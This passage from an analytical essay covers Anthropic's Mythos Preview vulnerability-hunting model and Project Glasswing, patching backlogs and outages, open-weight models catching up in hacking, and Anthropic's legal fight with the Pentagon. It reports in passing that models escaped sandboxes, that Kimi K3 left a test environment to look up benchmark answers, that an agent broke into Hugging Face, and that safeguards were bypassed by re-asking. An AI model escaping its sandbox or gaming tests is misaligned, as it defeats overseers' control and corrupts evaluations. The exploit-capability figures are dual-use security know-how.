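Another complaint is that many of the flaws are minor. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the example of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its developers had received 34 of the published reports from a scanning service that Anthropic launched in October. They had rejected 19 because they weren't vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet assessed the other nine. Two thirds of the Firefox flaws were rated high severity, so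 the quality of the findings seems to vary widely between projects. Mozilla also built its search system around its own code, whereas the new service leaves more of the checking to developers.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, traced 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic by November, and attackers had exploited only two of them. He sees this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The low number is hard to interpret, because the flaws could have been harmless, or developers could have fixed them before attackers learned of them. The catalogue also undercounts flaws, since Mozilla filed 316 bugs in Firefox 150 under three entries.

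Garrity also wondered whether the whole project was a marketing campaign. Calling a product too powerful to sell is good advertising, especially for a company about to sell shares. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page document on the model's abilities, its first for a model it was not putting on sale. But a cautious release can be both good publicity and justified. The results from Mozilla and the British institute don't depend on Anthropic's motives, and they are enough to show that the risk was real.

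### Project Glasswing and the wider releases

Anthropic responded to the risk by giving defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. About 50 organisations had access at first and could use the model only for cybersecurity, according to a digest of Anthropic's documentation, also titled *Project Glasswing*.

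Partners searched their own software and could directly fix any flaws they found. When Anthropic found flaws in other developers' software, its contractors checked the serious ones before Anthropic reported them privately to the developers. It promised to publish the details after this process ended, at most 135 days after the report. This gives developers time to prepare a patch but also puts pressure on them, since the flaws will become public whether or not they have fixed them.

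Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June and that Anthropic had invited about 150 more organisations. Widening access helps more defenders but also creates more ways for the model to leak. If each organisation had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the yearly chance of at least one leak would be about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. News outlets reported in April that people without permission had already gained access to Mythos Preview.

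In October Anthropic replaced the all-or-nothing approach with three levels of access for vetted security professionals. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks. For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked every task at the first request. At the lowest vetted level, for purely defensive work, they blocked 46. At the next level, for people authorised to test systems by attacking them, the safeguards blocked none. The model completed 34 tasks at that level, as many as it did without safeguards, so safety there depends on choosing the right people.

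The programme also covers the newer Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as better at finding flaws and less likely to break out of its test environment.

Staged release can only give defenders time, perhaps the six to twelve months Amodei expected rivals to need to match Mythos. Its value depends on how much software defenders repair in that time.

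### The backlog

Anthropic and its Glasswing partners have found far more flaws than they have repaired. The partners verified at least 129,000 between April and July, and Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey. VulnCheck reports that on 2 November Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 of the company's own findings, of which it had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. In the previous two months the ledger had gained 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes.

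*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives 217 as the number of fixes the project had produced. The total fixed with Mythos Preview's help must be higher, because Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single release. The ledger evidently leaves out much of what organisations find and fix in their own code, and Anthropic updates it only occasionally. Still, late record-keeping alone can't explain a gap of tens of thousands.

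The gap exists because searching has become cheap while repairing still takes people. Several dozen findings cost under $20,000 in total, or a few hundred dollars each. A developer then has to understand each flaw, change the code without breaking anything and release a new version. Mozilla could put more than 100 people on this, but much important software depends on a handful of volunteers. Anthropic's human checks couldn't keep up either, so its October service passes more of that work to the developers. AI can write patches too, but researchers at the security companies 1Password and Veracode have found that these can introduce new flaws.

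More than 1,600 of the findings duplicated flaws that someone else had reported. Some of those flaws may already have patches, which would make the backlog a little smaller than it looks. The duplicates are also a warning, because attackers can rediscover flaws just as researchers can.

### The race to install patches

Even a finished patch protects only the machines that have installed it. Suppose that machines install it at a steady rate over *T* days, and that attackers need *a* days to turn it into an exploit. On average, each machine is then open to attack for

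(*T* − *a*)² / 2*T* days

| Time to build the exploit | Time until every machine has the patch | Average exposure per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 30 days | 4.3 days |
| 1 day | 30 days | 14.0 days |
| 1 day | 10 days | 4.1 days |

If a model cuts the attackers' work from two weeks to a day, exposure more than triples. To bring it back to its original level, defenders have to install patches three times as fast, which leaves administrators less time to test whether a patch will break something.

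This may be what happened to the US National Security Agency (NSA), whose network for classified communications went offline on 17 November 2026. The agency said the network went down during routine maintenance. AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after the flaws were patched, and said, "That is what has happened at the NSA today" (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, 2026). Several other people gave CBS News the same explanation (*National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*). The network appeared to be working again by 20 November (DiMolfetta, *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*, 2026).

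Clayton's statement links the outage to AI-assisted searches for flaws in general, not to Mythos Preview in particular. It is much better evidence about the NSA's outage than about the others that month. Microsoft attributed its failure partly to a hidden defect in a network change it had begun in the summer, and said AI was not the cause. *AI May Be Breaking Everything* (Gil, 2026) cites a Washington Sun report that the NSA and Wall Street executives had privately blamed patches for AI-discovered flaws. JPMorgan Chase publicly blamed a software bug.

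At a congressional hearing on 18 November, Clayton said the outages were unrelated to one another but agreed that the rate of patching was increasing. Starks (2026), in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, also quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, who expected that faster patching might cause more frequent outages but still considered it vital. It is usually worth accepting an outage of a few days to keep out an intruder who might stay for months.

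### Who has gained so far

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to win in the long run. They compare Mythos Preview to fuzzers, programs that feed software random inputs until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but eventually became a standard part of defence. Mozilla argues that attackers used to have the advantage because they needed only one flaw and could have experts spend months looking for one that automated tools had missed. If defenders can cheaply find everything an expert could find, that advantage shrinks.

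The months up to December fit this view better than the most alarming predictions. Officials at the November hearing said they had seen no sign of adversaries exploiting the time it takes to install patches. The two flaws discovered by Anthropic that attackers did exploit were in Ghost, a program for publishing websites, and Rejetto HFS, a file-sharing server, not in a major browser or operating system.

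The public record is incomplete, though, because victims often discover a break-in months later or never report it. Someone breached an unclassified CIA system in November, but it was unclear who was responsible or whether they had used AI. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026) lists AI-powered attacks among the events of one week that month. The quiet may also be partly due to Anthropic's restrictions, in which case it could end when equally capable models become available without them.

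The balance between attackers and defenders probably differs from one kind of software to another. Firefox has a large security team and updates itself on most users' computers, so its users benefit almost as soon as Mozilla finds a flaw. If a hospital has an old scanner that the manufacturer no longer updates, finding a flaw in it doesn't help the hospital, but it gives an attacker with a similar AI model a way in.

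Mozilla's optimism also depends on the number of flaws being finite and on people still being able to understand the code. It warns that AI-written software could become too complicated for people to understand, with new flaws appearing as fast as models find the old ones. If AI triples the amount of new code and each line is as likely as before to contain a mistake, defenders will have three times as many new flaws to find. Mozilla plans to have models check each change to Firefox as its programmers make it, which would catch many flaws before users or attackers have a copy.

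## How soon Chinese and open-weight developers catch up

Lapshin and Kotova report that in mid-April 2026 Amodei suspected open-source models and Chinese developers would match Mythos within six to twelve months, or between mid-October 2026 and mid-April 2027. On 5 May he gave the same range for Chinese models alone and said companies had that long to fix their software, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*.

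The forecast was close to conventional wisdom. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) notes that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind in AI generally.

"Chinese" and "open-weight" are different categories. An open-weight model's parameters are public, so anyone can download and run it. The best open-weight models are Chinese, but Meta and Amazon have released American ones, and a Chinese company can keep its model's parameters private. For example, the Beijing company Moonshot AI sold access to its Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before publishing the parameters. A private Chinese model could help the Chinese government, but a criminal gang would much rather have a model it can download and run unsupervised.

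"Matching Mythos" could mean equal general ability or equal skill at hacking. It could also mean that anyone can use such a model without safeguards, which defenders have the most reason to fear.

### How followers catch up

A follower can read published research, hire people who worked for the leader and skip experiments the leader has shown don't work. Even just knowing that a result is possible helps, because a company can then spend money on it with less risk.

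Training also gets cheaper. In early 2025 Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that the cost of a model of given quality was falling roughly fourfold a year. If cheaper training were a follower's only advantage, a developer with a fraction *s* of the leader's budget would trail by

log(1/*s*) / log 4 years

A developer with a quarter of the leader's budget would be a year behind, and one with a tenth would be 20 months behind. A developer would need 63% of the leader's budget to trail by only four months. Chinese developers probably have much less than that, so they must be gaining a lot from sources other than their budgets.

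Distillation is one such source. The follower sends a stronger model many questions, throws out the bad answers and trains its own model on the rest. This can teach a model much faster than RL, because the model learns from every token of a worked answer instead of from one grade at the end. Developers routinely distil their own large models into small ones, but distilling a competitor's model breaks the competitor's terms of service.

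Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of "illicitly" extracting abilities from its models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a distilled model picks up its teacher's mannerisms, and he hoped researchers could turn this into a statistical test. Such a test would have to rule out innocent explanations, since a model can also pick up Claude's mannerisms from the many Claude answers people post online.

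Developers trying to catch up can't easily distil Mythos Preview's hacking skill, because few organisations have access to the model and Anthropic's public models block many hacking requests. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the best American models. But developers don't need to copy the skill, since general training in programming can produce it, as it did at Anthropic.

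### Chips

Amodei thinks a lack of chips is the main thing holding Chinese developers back. In July 2026 he argued that China can't make enough of its own, so by the scaling laws it can't build better models than the United States without American chips. He told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips in early 2025, some of them probably smuggled. He said export controls could not stop purchases of that size but could stop a company from getting a million chips, which would cost tens of billions of dollars.

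After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, so many people signed up that it ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscriptions (字母榜, *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The White House accused Moonshot that month of using banned Nvidia chips (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). If the accusation is true, some chips are getting past US export controls, and Moonshot's results are weaker evidence of what Chinese companies can do without American chips.

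Nvidia objects that the controls send Chinese customers to Huawei, which helps Huawei improve its chips. Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years, but thought the critical period would end by 2030.

A shortage of chips is a bigger obstacle to taking the lead than to catching up. If costs keep falling fourfold a year, a training run that is too big for a Chinese company today may be affordable in a year or two. So Amodei can consistently believe both that chip controls would keep China from overtaking the United States and that a Chinese company would match Mythos within a year.

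### General ability

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, published its parameters on 27 July, and released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the newer model as K3 with far more RL across "hundreds of downstream domains" and reports gains in all of them. The reported gains fit Amodei's expectation that broad RL would keep improving models.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he counted the days between its release and that of the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high. K3 was 95 days behind. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

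Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach K3.1 Pro's score, around the start of September, so K3.1 Pro scores higher than Fable 5, which set Epoch AI's record in June. Raschka's method excludes Mythos Preview because it was never on general sale, but it is two months older than Fable 5 and was probably not much more capable overall. K3.1 Pro has therefore probably matched Mythos Preview in general ability within seven months of the interview, near the early end of Amodei's range.

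Other measurements give lags of several months. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three in an earlier estimate. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

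### Why the real gap may be larger

Counting back to the first closed model with an equal or higher score can make the lag look too short, because top scores rise in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 in January and its successor scores 160 in July. By this method, an open model that scores 151 in September is two months behind, although it scores only one point higher than the January model. The same problem may affect Epoch's figures. The average gap was eight points, which closed models take almost seven months to gain at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

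Public tests can also understate how far behind a developer is, because developers can train their models on similar questions and the answers may end up in the training data. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 got out of a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

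A test that was hard when it came out can later become too easy to show a new gap between models. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 had nearly caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o in composite scores from the research firm SemiAnalysis, at 94.1 against 95.5. But three months earlier OpenAI had introduced o1, whose long reasoning gave OpenAI a new lead on much harder problems.

K3.1 Pro's results are uneven too. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests programming agents, Moonshot reports a score of 65.7%, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. On a scientific version of the test, K3.1 Pro scored 38.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 63.3%, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro came 13th on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they do in people's real work sessions, but first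 among open-weight models.

The closed companies also keep releasing new models. In October, K3.1 Pro was three points behind Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, which by then included newer ones (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). All these comparisons measure the lag from the date a closed model goes on sale, when its developer may already have been using it for months.

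These problems matter more for estimating how far K3.1 Pro is behind today's leaders than for judging whether it has caught up with a model from April. It would still be behind the April model only if its results on private tests and in real work were much worse than its index score suggests.

### Hacking ability

Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on the simulated 32-step attack that Mythos Preview had faced in April, with the same limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The figures for the two Claude models come from the British institute's April tests, and the rest from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026):

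| Model | Date of model | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 |
| Leading American models | by July 2026 | 28.5 |

K3 was slightly better than Opus 4.6, which is five months older, and clearly worse than Mythos Preview. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while Mythos Preview finished three times. Ten attempts are too few to conclude much from that difference.

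K3 did worse at writing exploits. The institutes gave it 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' programs. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the leading American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). As of July, the forecast had not come true for hacking.

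K3.1 Pro was much stronger than K3 on xdev-bench-hard, Moonshot's own test, which is built from recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to run its own code on a system with its protections switched on (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, and a version of K3.1 Pro with no special precautions solved 90.5%. Moonshot then removed security-related material from two stages of training, and the model it released solved 81.0%.

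Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of the model's gains since K3. As with Mythos Preview, the skill had improved as the model got better at programming, without anyone setting out to teach it.

Mythos Preview has no published result on xdev-bench-hard. The test also includes a hint, so it measures how well models write exploits more than how well they find flaws. But outside testing confirms that K3.1 Pro improved a lot. Franzen reports that it scored 64% on Artificial Analysis's index of hacking skills, up from 41% for K3. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 57% on that index, although it did better than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test, with 85.7%.

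Earlier measurements by Britain's AISI also suggest that open-weight models should be reaching Mythos Preview's level about now. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind closed models in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Counted from April, the newer range ends in November 2026 and the older one in February 2027. But AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

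At least one of the abilities that made Mythos Preview alarming has already spread. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report that GLM 5.3, a successor to GLM-5.2, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Mythos Preview, could hardly write Firefox exploits.

The forecast has plausibly come true for hacking too, but nobody has published a comparison of K3.1 Pro with Mythos Preview's April results, which would settle the question. If K3.1 Pro falls short, the forecast could still come true if one of its successors matches those results by mid-April.

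K3.1 Pro is too large to run on a home computer. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so holding them in memory takes at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. But a criminal group could rent the chips, and no company would be monitoring what it did with them. Refusals are not much of an obstacle either. In the government tests, K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attacking any target, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the British testers just asked again.

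According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot's stated aim is to avoid releasing parameters that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and K3.1 Pro trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. This rule keeps open models from leading, but it allows them to become more dangerous whenever closed models do. A fixed limit on hacking ability would better protect hospitals with old software, but Moonshot would then fall further behind its competitors every month.

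### The dispute over open weights

Kimi K3's release led the Trump administration to consider action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies responded with a letter urging the government not to restrict open weights. Google and OpenAI signed it later, but Anthropic did not. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

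Amodei replied in late July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He said a ban on Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

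His disagreement with the letter is over safety. Its signatories argue that openness lets more people test and strengthen the models society relies on. A good example is the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent. Closed models refused to help with the defence because they couldn't tell defenders from attackers, so Hugging Face used an open Chinese model. Amodei answers that developers can't monitor or withdraw open models and can hardly put guardrails on them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who adds that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

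Vetted access to closed models would give defenders such as Hugging Face much of what they need. An open model would help attackers more than it would help organisations that already have access to a closed one. But a small company in a country where Anthropic has vetted nobody may have no way to check its software without an open model.

Amodei's proposals would do little about the models that worry him most. An American testing law could bind Meta and Amazon, and perhaps cloud companies that host Chinese models, but it could not stop Moonshot from publishing parameters in Beijing. Chip controls are aimed mainly at his other fear, that the Chinese government will use superior AI for lasting military dominance or repression. He says the controls help only indirectly against attackers.

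Amodei also wants the controls so that the United States has time to make its own models safe. He told ChinaTalk that if the country were two years ahead, it could spend perhaps six months of that lead on safety. If the lead is three or four months, as Raschka and Epoch measure it, the United States doesn't have six months to spend. Amodei can take this as proof that the controls need to be much tighter, and his critics as a sign that years of controls have not produced the lead he wanted.

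In September he renewed the call for restrictions in an essay about slowing AI down, and Chinese commentators attacked his motives. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) carries an article from the Global Times, a state-run newspaper. In it, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University says Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, says Amodei contradicts himself by asking China to cooperate on slowing AI while trying to widen America's lead over China.

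Anthropic does have a commercial interest in a ban. K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Opus 5.5, and Amodei admitted that a ban would shield American companies from competition. But his position on chips antagonises Nvidia, which supplies Anthropic and agreed to invest in it. Amodei would probably answer Xiang that China has little incentive to agree to a slowdown while it is level with the United States, though China could reply that it has little reason to trust a country that is trying to hold it back.

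In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and to restrict exports of AI tools that find vulnerabilities, citing the danger to critical infrastructure and government systems, AsiaOne reports. The draft was still open for public comment late that month. If the final rules cover published model parameters, China could use the rules to stop Moonshot from releasing a more dangerous successor, which the United States has no direct power to do.

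## The dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and weapons

Amodei fears that the Chinese government would use superior AI for repression, and he also wants limits on what his own government can do with AI. The apparent headline of his Financial Times interview, "I don't want AI turned on our own people," sums up this position, which had already brought Anthropic into open conflict with the Pentagon.

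### What Anthropic refused and what it allowed

Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare covers fully autonomous weapons, which attack without human involvement.

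Those terms let the military use Claude for many purposes, including analysing foreign intelligence, carrying out cyberattacks and collecting some kinds of intelligence. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

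Amodei had a different reason for each refusal. He told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. A weapon that chose the right target 99% of the time would still hit about ten wrong targets in 1,000 attacks. That objection weakens as models improve, and in his June essay Amodei sees a legitimate case for using such weapons against foreign adversaries, with Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example. Better models strengthen his objection to surveillance, because they can infer more about people from the same data.

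### From contract to blacklisting

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include similar wording to what the Pentagon had sought.

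By then, a second dispute had begun over Claude's use in the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. An Anthropic official reportedly asked an executive at Palantir, a software contractor, how Claude had been used. Fortune (2026) reported that the executive took the question as disapproval. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to the military and essential to it.

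On 26 February Amodei said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fortune, 2026). Amodei later told CBS News that the Pentagon had not agreed to his exceptions "in any meaningful way".

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation on X. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. That morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, had emailed him that they were "very close" to a deal.

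Amodei had made things worse with a memo to staff, which leaked hours before the letter arrived. In it, he blamed the dispute on his failure to give Trump "dictator-style praise". He apologised in The Economist's *An interview with Dario Amodei* (2026), but said Anthropic would still sue.

### What the designation means for contractors

Hegseth wrote in his post that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". For example, an aircraft manufacturer with 10,000 employees, 500 of whom work on military systems, would have had to stop buying Claude for all 10,000. Read literally, the post would also have stopped Google, which has a Pentagon contract, from renting Anthropic the chips that run Claude.

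The formal designations are narrower. Anthropic (2026) describes two in a court brief. One, under Section 3252 of Title 10, lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or to command troops. The other, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, excludes Claude from the Pentagon's information systems, including where contractors would bring it in. On that reading, the manufacturer has to remove Claude only from its military work. Microsoft interpreted the designation similarly and said it could keep offering Anthropic's products to every customer except the Pentagon.

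In practice, separating the 500 from everyone else may cost more than switching all 10,000 to another model. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions, and one partner replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

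Amodei told The Economist that the official designation would affect "a small fraction of our business". In court, Anthropic said the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Both statements can be true because the larger estimate is for a scenario in which Anthropic loses all business with federal agencies and defence contractors.

### Two courts, two laws

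Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review a designation under the 2018 law.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 designation | Probable retaliation for speech |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Left the other designation in force during the case | Reluctance to manage military purchasing in wartime |
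| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims | Retaliation, no prior hearing, no sign of sabotage |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law, 2–1 | That law requires no bad motive |

Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. In August Judge Rita Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would do so. Michael had written the Pentagon's four-page justification one business day after Hegseth announced the conclusion. In March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he argued only that it might alter a future version. Lin also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She left the Pentagon free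 to stop buying Claude.

The 2018 law's broader definition covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They considered the lack of advance notice harmless because Anthropic had since presented its arguments to the Pentagon and lost.

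The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, so both rulings can stand. They differ more sharply over the Pentagon's motive. Katsas and Rao thought it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, while Lin thought it acted because Anthropic complained in public. Timing can't settle this, since Amodei refused and complained in the same statement. Hegseth had tied his threat to the contract term two days earlier, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view. But Michael wrote that the risk grew partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and hostility in the press has no bearing on whether Claude works. A contract dispute also can't explain a ban on all business with Anthropic. Lin's account is more convincing for that ban, while the formal designation plausibly had both motives.

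On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, complaining that it had received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported a rehearing and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026).

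The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018. At the start of December, one of the designations against Anthropic had been struck down and the other was still in force.

### Officials who wanted Mythos anyway

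Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, less than five weeks after the Pentagon's letter. It had already briefed several agencies on the model, and on 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. News outlets reported around then that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun using Mythos.

Civilian agencies could do this because Lin's March injunction had suspended Trump's order, and neither designation applied to them. The NSA's case is harder to explain, because it belongs to the Pentagon, where the designation under the 2018 law remained in force. Although the Pentagon had allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, it would be odd to start using a new one during that period.

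Lin took the interest in Mythos as a sign that officials didn't really see Anthropic as a saboteur. That interest is weaker evidence against the D.C. Circuit's position, because a government can want an excellent tool for finding software flaws and still not want the tool's maker to set conditions on military operations.

### Who decides what the military may do

The government bases its case on democratic control. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain him, but none of them chose Amodei. Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would "hold any veto power" over the Pentagon.

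There is also a practical argument against the exclusions. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. A commander couldn't wait for a company's approval if missiles were minutes from a base. The limits of the exclusions are also unclear. Mass surveillance includes tracking everybody but not tracking one suspect, and somebody would have to decide whether it includes tracking 10,000 people at a demonstration.

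Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the government's position, objects to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology" (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). The D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic has such control because it trains each new version of its model. The Pentagon could keep an old version that Anthropic can't alter, but the judges thought the Pentagon couldn't use AI "trapped in amber" while the technology advanced.

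Anthropic answers that it cannot view, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests every new version before using it. Every AI developer shapes its models through training, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

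At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said the government could simply not buy Claude if it didn't meet their needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. This is a good answer to the democratic argument, which justifies choosing a supplier that sets no conditions but not penalising one that does. The Pentagon did find other suppliers, and in September it was about to finish moving its classified AI work off Claude, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

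### How legal data becomes a profile

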